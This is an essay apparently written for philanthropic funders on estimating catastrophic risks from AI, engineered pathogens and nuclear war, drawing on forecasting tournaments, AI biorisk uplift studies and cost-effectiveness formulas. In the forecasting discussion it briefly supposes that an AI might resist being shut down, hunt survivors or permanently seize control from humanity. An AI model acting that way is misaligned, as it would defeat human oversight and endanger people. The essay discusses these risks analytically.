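The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, tried to address this problem with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held between June and October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Superforecasters had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a couple of years. The institute recruited the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, 14 in biological risk and 13 in nuclear weapons.

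The experts weren't representative of their fields. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes its finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In 2014, Berger worried that his sources were similarly unrepresentative.

In the first of the tournament's four stages, participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. The institute later put them into teams, and each team wrote up the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower figures, along with the main points of disagreement. Participants could revise their own forecasts as they went, and the institute paid prizes for persuasive reasoning.

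The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters, so for dates after 2030 it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. There is some evidence for that over short periods, but none yet over long ones.

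The method matters because participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, but in the top-scoring fifth it was 0.088%. Hadshar cautions against relying on the lower number because superforecasters outscored experts mainly by predicting one another. They are a small community who have discussed forecasting together for years, so they may have scored well simply because they know what their friends think.

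The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Its funders feared that open discussion of engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so participants answered questions about these pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Only seven biological experts completed the final survey.

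The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 alongside Ord's estimates for 2120. The experts in each of the first three rows are specialists in that risk.

| Risk | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Existential catastrophe, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
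| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters in every row. The gap was widest for AI in percentage points, but in relative terms it was widest for extinction from engineered pathogens, where the experts' figure was 100 times higher. That figure comes from only seven experts.

The written arguments help explain the gaps. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjust it. They had one for natural pandemics. Most teams thought that a disease had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of it happening again by 2100. The superforecasters lowered that to 3.63% and the biological experts to 8.14%. Teams most often cited modern medicine as the reason.

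Past events are much less useful for estimating the risk of nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* explains that most forecasters put the base rate at zero, because the bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than 10% of humanity. Some then applied the "rule of three", under which the yearly probability of something that hasn't happened in n years is unlikely to exceed 3/n. After 77 years the limit is 3.9% a year. That compounds to about 95% over the 78 years to 2100, so the rule excludes almost no estimate of the risk for that period.

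The two groups' estimates differed by only a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven for extinction. They may disagree less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

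AI catastrophes have no base rate. Sceptics stressed the logistical difficulty of killing everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. Worried participants replied that an AI could use many possible methods, might want to stop people from shutting it down, and would have to succeed only once.

### Why discussion barely closed the gap

The institute had hoped that four months of argument, with payments for persuading others, would bring the groups closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much. They find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence methodically, because such people should learn from each other. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views, and do so more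 freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI fitted this description. Their long-range forecasts were especially extreme but their short-range ones weren't, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Several participants offered more mundane explanations for the lack of agreement in comments on the institute's announcement. They had argued in written threads with about a dozen teammates they knew only by username, and sometimes waited over a week for a reply. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better format might have changed more minds, but a different format didn't produce agreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller follow-up project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an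 existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

I would not average numbers like these, and a funder does not have to.

A funder can calculate a grant's value at both ends of the range and see whether the decision changes. If a grant to reduce AI risk is worth funding even at the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction, the eightfold gap between their estimate and the experts' doesn't affect the decision. If it is worth funding only at the experts' 3%, the funder should recognize that the decision relies on that estimate.

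The two groups differed less in how they would spend money than in their forecasts. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. But when asked after the tournament how they would allocate $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on the risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

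The wording of a question can affect an estimate more than who answers it. In a parallel survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An institute employee guessed that the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, but nobody had tested this. Before relying on a very small percentage, a funder could ask the same advisers for odds as well.

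### Checking the forecasts against events

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

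The rest of the results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found almost no correlation between a participant's short-term accuracy and their view of any long-term risk.

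A forecast of extinction caused by AI combines a judgment about how soon very capable systems will arrive with a judgment about how dangerous they would be. The 38 questions tested only the timing, and the results suggest that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table's because fewer people answered.) A funder who trusts the superforecasters about the danger but not about the timing should use something closer to 1%.

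More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### How new evidence moves an estimate

Funders can't wait for 2030, and evidence arrives in the meantime. Two studies of whether AI helps people cause epidemics point in opposite directions.

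*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. If a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert thought the risk would be 1.5% a year. Over ten years, these yearly risks compound to about 3% and 14%.

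Most respondents did not expect AI to reach such capabilities until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists within months of the survey. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites the fivefold figure as part of its case for new donors to enter the field.

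The figure is a forecast, however, not a measurement of what AI does. It may also reflect more than the effect of this tool, because an expert who hears that AI has caught up with virologists by 2025 also learns that AI is advancing faster than expected, which might raise the risk in other ways.

The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of AI directly. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with their biological safety filters switched off.

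The main test was whether participants could complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and its members tended to get further through each procedure before failing. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

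So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose a funder had thought AI was equally likely to have no effect or to triple a novice's odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would have missed one 27% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would have found no significant effect about 95% of the time. The funder's probability for a tripling should therefore fall from 50% to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.95), or 22%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so the same calculation lowers the probability of a doubling from 50% to only 40%. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range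 from 0.74 to 2.62.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues measured how much the result changed people's minds. They surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 40%. When 65 of the respondents learned the actual figures, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

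The starting figure of 0.3% is surprisingly low. AI had already matched the virologists by the time of this survey, so the earlier experts' reasoning implied a risk near 1.5%. The respondents and the definition of an outbreak differed slightly, but the most likely explanation is that people expected the world to be more dangerous once AI passed the test than they judged it to be after AI had passed. When a condition is met, a funder should ask experts for a new estimate instead of adopting the one they gave in advance.

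The two studies also measured different things. The virology test covers knowledge, and in the trial knowledge wasn't enough for beginners who had never handled cells. Scale Labs, by contrast, reports that novices with AI outscored trained experts on several computer-based biology tests. Neither the virology test nor the trial shows what AI does for someone who already has laboratory skills, who may be the more dangerous person to help. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their result is weak evidence about later ones. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

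A funder with tens of millions of dollars to spend on biosecurity could afford such a repeat. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. That looks cheap for a study that can shift the central estimate by a third. The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum. METR proposes running similar trials about twice a year and says the main obstacle is finding people who can organise them.

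### How much a catastrophe short of extinction counts

A probability is useful only together with a judgment of how bad the event would be. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) accepts that the long-term future matters most but argues that catastrophes short of extinction still deserve attention. He explains why Open Philanthropy, where he worked, rejected the view, common among people who give great weight to future generations, that only extinction really matters because humanity would eventually recover from anything less.

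Beckstead pointed out that the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel in history, and that historians don't agree on what caused it. No one knows whether it would continue after a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people, because there is almost no precedent. The 1918 influenza and the Second World War each killed 5% of humanity or less. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it came before the rapid progress began. A modern catastrophe might destroy the few places where most innovative science happens, or leave the world vulnerable to a lasting dictatorship or a second disaster. Beckstead thought recovery was more likely than not, but far from certain.

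He then argued that, for almost every risk, a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions is much more likely than extinction, so even a modest chance of never recovering from one could threaten the long-term future about as much as extinction does. He allowed that AI might be an exception. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that some people would survive most disasters in bunkers or remote places, but that a hostile superintelligence could go looking for them.

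The tournament's medians show how much depends on this choice. Let E be the probability of extinction, C the probability of a catastrophe (including extinction), and w the badness of a catastrophe short of extinction, as a fraction of extinction's. The total risk is E + w(C − E). On Beckstead's argument, w is the chance that civilisation never recovers. For a funder who counts only people alive today, w is the share of them who die, which is at least 10% by the tournament's definition. A funder who cares only about extinction sets w at zero.

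| Value of w | Forecasts used | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | Superforecasters | 0.56% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| 0.3 | Superforecasters | 0.91% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 0 | Experts | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| 0.1 | Experts | 3.9% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | Experts | 5.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

On the superforecasters' figures, AI is five times as serious as nuclear war if only extinction counts. The two are equally serious when w is about 0.14, and nuclear war ranks first at higher values. On the experts' figures, AI always ranks first, but nuclear war ranks above engineered pathogens once w passes about 0.08. That change in ranking is uncertain because it depends on estimates from seven experts on biological risk. Williams reports that biological risk ranks last for both catastrophe and extinction when all the tournament's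 experts are pooled.

Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate, and the value of w is a guess. But funders who don't choose a value for w still assume one implicitly. Quoting only extinction probabilities sets w to zero, which favours AI, while treating every catastrophe as equally bad sets it to one, which favours nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures.

Counting deaths also leaves out disasters that kill few people, which matters mainly for AI. If AI systems permanently took control from humanity without killing many people, that would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under the tournament's definitions. Ord's definition would include it, which may partly explain why his figure for AI is more than three times the experts' figure for extinction. A funder who fears that outcome needs a separate estimate of it, which the tournament doesn't provide.

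## Estimating what an extra dollar achieves

A funder who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% still has to work out how much another $10 million would reduce that chance. Funders usually do this by putting numbers on importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### Turning the three tests into a formula

Each test becomes a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
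- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in spending
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in spending ÷ extra dollar

When a funder multiplies the three, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in spending" cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving 1% of a problem saves 1,000 lives, and that 1% more spending solves 0.1% of it. If the field spends $100 million a year, a $1 million grant is a 1% increase and saves 100 lives. The same grant to a field that spends $1 billion a year is a 0.1% increase and saves 10 lives.

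*Against neglectedness* argues that the cancelling terms add nothing, so a funder might as well estimate good done per dollar directly. The algebra is correct, and splitting the estimate helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. Spending often is, but tractability rarely is. The same critique points out that the ratios fail when nobody has spent anything, because any grant is then an infinite percentage increase.

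Cotton-Barratt reached a similar formula by considering research problems of unknown difficulty, where the solution might need slightly more money or a thousand times more. If other funders' spending grows steadily, the value of an extra dollar is roughly B × p / (R × ln(y/z)), where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, he guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the total so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each extra dollar would be worth 1,000 × 0.5 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

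Because of the logarithm, the answer depends surprisingly little on how hard the problem is. If fusion needed 10,000 times the spending so far instead of 100 times, the logarithm would be 9.2 and each dollar would still be worth $11. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two tests, unless the problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine.

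Nobody will solve pandemics or nuclear war in a single discovery, so a funder needs a version in which money removes risk gradually. A simple one assumes that every doubling of a year's spending removes the same share of the risk:

risk removed = p × k × log₂((S + d)/S)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, taken from the forecasts and surveys in the previous section, k is the share of the risk that each doubling of spending removes, S is current yearly spending, and d is the new grant. The logarithm is the number of doublings the grant provides. A grant as large as the whole field's spending is one doubling, while $10 million added to $600 million is about 0.024 of one.

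### A worked example

All the inputs in this table are invented. The grant is $10 million in each case.

| Risk | p | k | S | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 5% | $600 million | 6.0 in 100,000 |
| Biosecurity | 1% | 10% | $150 million | 9.3 in 100,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 2% | $50 million | 5.3 in 100,000 |

For AI, the calculation is 0.05 × 0.05 × log₂(610/600) ≈ 0.00006. Although the AI catastrophe is five times as likely as the biological one, the biosecurity grant removes more risk because its field is a quarter of the size and each doubling of funding there reduces risk by twice the proportion.

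Changing one input by a factor of two can overturn this ranking. If p for AI is 10% instead of 5%, the AI grant removes 11.9 in 100,000 and comes first. If p stays at 5% but k for biosecurity is 5% instead of 10%, the biosecurity grant removes 4.7 in 100,000 and comes last. Tractability can therefore change the ranking even if Cotton-Barratt is right that it seldom changes an answer by more than a factor of ten or so. Nobody has measured k for any of these risks, so the choice of grant can depend on the input with the least evidence.

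A funder can at least check whether a value of k is believable by working out what it implies for a 100-fold increase in spending, which is about 6.6 doublings. A k of 10% implies that the increase would remove two-thirds of the biological risk, and a k of 2% implies that it would remove 13% of the nuclear risk. If two-thirds seems too hopeful, the k for biological risk should be lower.

Another check is to compare these estimates with other people's assumptions. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes a model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie in which a $250 billion biosecurity programme removes 1% of the risk of extinction from biological causes. In the table, $10 million removes 0.9% of the biological risk. The first few million dollars in a field should buy more than the last few billion, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Spending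 $250 billion on top of $150 million is 10.7 doublings, so with a k of 10% the programme would remove more than 100% of the risk, which is impossible. To match Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1%, k would have to be about 0.09%, and the biosecurity grant would remove 0.09 in 100,000 instead of 9.3. Their 1% is also an assumption, and it concerns only extinction. Still, a funder who can't rule out either value of k is uncertain about the grant's effect by a factor of about a hundred.

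### Why each extra dollar buys less

Under the formula, a second $10 million for nuclear work lowers the risk by 4.4 in 100,000, down from 5.3 for the first. A second $10 million for AI lowers it by 5.9, almost as much as the first. In a small field, a third grant can be only ordinary value even when the first was excellent.

Returns usually diminish because funders take the best opportunities first. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, add that many projects make each other less valuable. In their illustration, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and a 10% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research practices would halve the first probability, and a system that monitors wastewater for unfamiliar germs would halve the second. Either project alone would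 reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. Once one is in place, the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point, so adding the two separate estimates would overstate their combined effect.

Returns can also rise before they fall. A field with no training programme and no experienced researchers may be unable to use its first few grants well, and a grant that creates a training programme makes later grants more useful. The formula leaves this out, so it suits established fields better than new ones.

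### What counts as current spending

The invented $600 million for AI is close to what philanthropists actually give. Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI.

The total has probably grown since. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. (Coefficient's public database shows $324.3 million for its whole AI fund.) For 2026, the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists plans for $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures and $20 million to $40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that SFF gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity.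 The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Some of this money may be for other causes, and some may be counted twice when one funder advises another, but philanthropy for AI safety could well exceed $600 million in 2026.

In biosecurity, the figure depends mostly on what a funder counts. Philanthropists spend very roughly $1 billion a year on biosecurity, broadly defined, and most of it comes from health funders such as the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation. Perhaps 4% of that, or $40 million, goes to the engineered and worst-case threats that catastrophic-risk funders care about. Ruhl's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* likewise finds that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on health security but neglect the most dangerous threats.

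The next table keeps p and k from the worked example and changes only S.

| Spending counted in S | S | Risk removed by $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI: philanthropy at the 2024 level | $600 million | 6.0 in 100,000 |
| AI: the same, plus an invented $1 billion from companies | $1.6 billion | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| Biosecurity: philanthropy for worst-case threats | $40 million | 32 in 100,000 |
| Biosecurity: all philanthropy | $1 billion | 1.4 in 100,000 |
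| Biosecurity: US government spending in 2019 | $3 billion | 0.5 in 100,000 |
| Nuclear weapons: philanthropy | $30 million | 8.3 in 100,000 |

Biosecurity can rank first or last, depending on which row a funder uses. The choice isn't arbitrary, because k has to describe the same spending as S. A k of 10% might be reasonable for doubling the $40 million spent on worst-case threats, but that doesn't make it reasonable for doubling a $3 billion government budget, much of which, as Shulman and Thornley note, is poorly suited to extreme biological threats.

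As in the screening stage, other funding counts only if it pays for the same job as the grant, whether it comes from governments or companies. When an AI company trains its models to refuse requests for help with weapons, that spending counts because a donor might otherwise fund the work. But a company can't pay for a truly independent test of its own models, so its safety budget is a poor measure of how much funding such tests already have. There seems to be no reliable total for what AI companies spend on reducing catastrophic risk, which is another reason to estimate S for a particular job instead of the whole field.

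Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* explains how defining a problem's boundaries inconsistently inflates back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs) of importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). Someone arguing for better decision-making in institutions might measure importance by how much good saner governments would do, but measure neglectedness by counting only people who use that label for their work. This count leaves out everyone else who improves governments, so the problem looks more neglected than it is.

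Broad definitions can also make a cause look better without changing what the money buys. In Lizka's example, a charity plans to vaccinate 100 people, then redefines its cause to include 100,000 others in a war zone whom it has little hope of reaching. Importance rises about a thousandfold. By a common rule of thumb, tractability varies by no more than a factor of 100, so a careless analyst lowers it by only that much. The cause then seems ten times better, even though the money still goes to the original 100 people. Funders can avoid this mistake by counting only the part of the problem that the grant could affect. Lizka doubts, for instance, that any amount of technical research could reduce the risk from rogue AI to zero, so a funder shouldn't count the whole risk when estimating what such research could achieve.

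The value of an extra dollar also depends on future spending. In Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra dollar brings a solution forward by 1/R years, where R is spending in the year the solution arrives. If AI safety spending is five times higher by then, a dollar given today brings the solution forward by only a fifth as much as it would if spending stayed at its current level. Spending could rise that much soon. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that about $370 billion in new philanthropic wealth could support $37 billion to $100 billion a year in giving across all causes. If AI safety received 3% of the lower figure, it would get $1.1 billion a year. However, money that would arrive too late to prevent a catastrophe doesn't reduce the value of a grant today.

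The formula also treats every donor's dollar alike, although some donors' dollars achieve more. Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Good Ventures declines some strong grants, such as those to certain conservative policy groups. Other grantees want most of their money to come from other funders, so a dollar from a new donor may let them accept another from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving makes this claim when recruiting donors, but the mechanism is plausible. The new donor should take credit for the Good Ventures dollar only to the extent that Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something less useful.

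### Putting a value on the risk removed

To compare these grants with other charitable spending, a funder has to estimate how bad the catastrophe would be. If it would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, the biosecurity grant in the worked example saves about 74,000 lives in expectation, because it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 9.3 in 100,000. That is $134 per life saved, compared with about $5,000 for malaria nets.

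The grant saves more lives per dollar than the nets as long as k is above 0.27%. At 0.09%, the value that fits Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption, the grant would cost about $14,000 per life saved, which is more than the nets cost. A funder therefore needs some reason to think k is above 0.27%, but doesn't need to know its exact value.

Governments value a life at far more than it costs a charity to save one. Shulman and Thornley use this to argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They consider a ten-year programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a national system for detecting new germs, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They project that the programme would cost less than $400 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people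 by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of 9 billion. If Americans died at the same rate, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life in its safety rules is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. These assumptions are deliberately cautious. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

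The weak part of this estimate is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as modest but do not derive. They put the total risk for the decade at 1.85%, based mainly on Ord's estimates. The programme would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points, or about a thirtieth of that risk. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it would need to remove about a third of the risk, which is much harder to believe.

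Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can use evidence from a disaster that has happened. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1%. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures would cost.

A programme that passes a government's cost-benefit test isn't necessarily a good use of a donor's money. If it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. That is $80,000 per life, 16 times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. Even a cut of 0.5 points would cost $16,000 per life. These figures are averages, and the measures within the programme differ widely. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI, although Ord considers it the largest risk.

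A donor can look for the cheapest measures or try to get the government to pay. The second approach relies on leverage, the amount of other people's money that each dollar of a grant redirects. Suppose a $10 million campaign raised the chance of the government adopting the whole $400 billion programme by 1 in 1,000. The campaign would save 5,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $2,000 spent on it. This estimate doesn't subtract the good the government could otherwise have done with the $400 billion.

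### How much future generations add

Longtermists, who give great weight to the long-term future, think that counting only present lives misses most of what is at stake in extinction. Thorstad quotes Bostrom's calculation that if Earth supported a billion people for another billion years, 10¹⁶ people would live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

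Shulman and Thornley think this argument goes too far. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should demand enormous sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that. They also expect a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis to fund most of the best protection against extinction anyway. A strict longtermist would differ mainly by paying for refuges where a few survivors could rebuild, and by spending less on nuclear risk, since a nuclear war is far more likely to kill billions than to end humanity.

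Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully. He disputes the arithmetic, because preventing extinction in one century doesn't protect humanity in later ones. *High risk, low reward* sets out a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A world that survives this century can expect v/r of value in total, counting this century. At a risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries' worth. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × r to the chance of surviving. Multiplying that by v/r gives f × v, so even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value. The result doesn't depend on r, because a higher risk gives a funder more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save.

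Thorstad also doubts that so many people will be born. Fertility has fallen below the replacement rate in most rich countries and is falling in most others. He cites projections by the economists Geruso and Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

The table shows what these assumptions imply for an invented $10 million grant that cuts this century's extinction risk by one in a million.

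| People at stake | Number | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| Future births if fertility stays low | 20–30 billion | 20,000–30,000 | $330–$500 |
| 10 billion people a century, 20% risk per century | 50 billion | 50,000 | $200 |
| 10 billion people a century, 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 1 million | $10 |
| Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion | $0.001 |

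Every row shows a lower cost per life than malaria nets, so a funder who trusts that the grant cuts the risk by one in a million can make it without settling the dispute. If the grant cuts the risk by only one in a billion, each cost is a thousand times higher. Bostrom's figure then gives $1 per life, and the other rows range from $10,000 to $1.25 million. The dispute matters most when a grant's effect is tiny or unknown.

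One version of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model put the cost of their $250 billion programme at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumed a 20% extinction risk per century from all causes and supposed that the programme would lower biological risk only in this century. These assumptions raised the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. But in the version of the model with the highest biological risk, and with a total risk of 1% per century, the programme would cost $50 or less per year of life saved, which is still less than the charities' figure.

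The most important reply is that extinction risk may be high now and much lower later, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value falls to 2.8 centuries. Some people, including a reader commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, expect risk to fall because richer societies will spend more on survival. Thorstad answers that the largest risks come from new technology, which growth tends to bring, and that countries underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

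He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by giving control of civilisation to a single entity able to manage the other risks. His analysis therefore leaves out a question that many funders need answered. Someone who thinks well-designed AI would make later centuries safe has a reason to value AI safety far more than the simple model allows, though the strength of that reason depends on how likely the prediction is to be right.

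Others reply that even a small chance of a huge population makes the expected number of future people very large. If there is a 1% chance that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is right, the expected number is at least 10¹⁴. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, considers futures with as many as 10⁵² people. In the forum discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, one participant argues that such numbers are not vanishingly unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and few seem opposed. The participant also expects low fertility to recover eventually, as people inclined to have more children make up more of the population.

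A sceptic in that discussion asks how a grant today would raise the chance of reaching that future. The sceptic says preventing extinction this year might only postpone it to next year, and knows of no model that connects a lower risk now with lasting safety. Philip Trammell, who says he isn't defending longtermism itself, uses asteroid monitoring as his example because scientists can predict its effects fairly well. Thorstad cites an estimate that early asteroid detection cost 14 cents per life saved. But few longtermists put asteroids first, and nobody can predict the effects of an AI grant as precisely.

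The number of future people multiplies the value of every grant against extinction by the same factor, so it doesn't help a funder choose between preventing extinction by AI and preventing extinction by an engineered germ, unless one of those grants also changes the risk in later centuries. It does affect how either grant compares with buying malaria nets or preventing a nuclear war that most people would survive. Thorstad's population figures reduce the difference in harm between extinction and a very large war, which favours nuclear work.

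### Testing assumptions with a model

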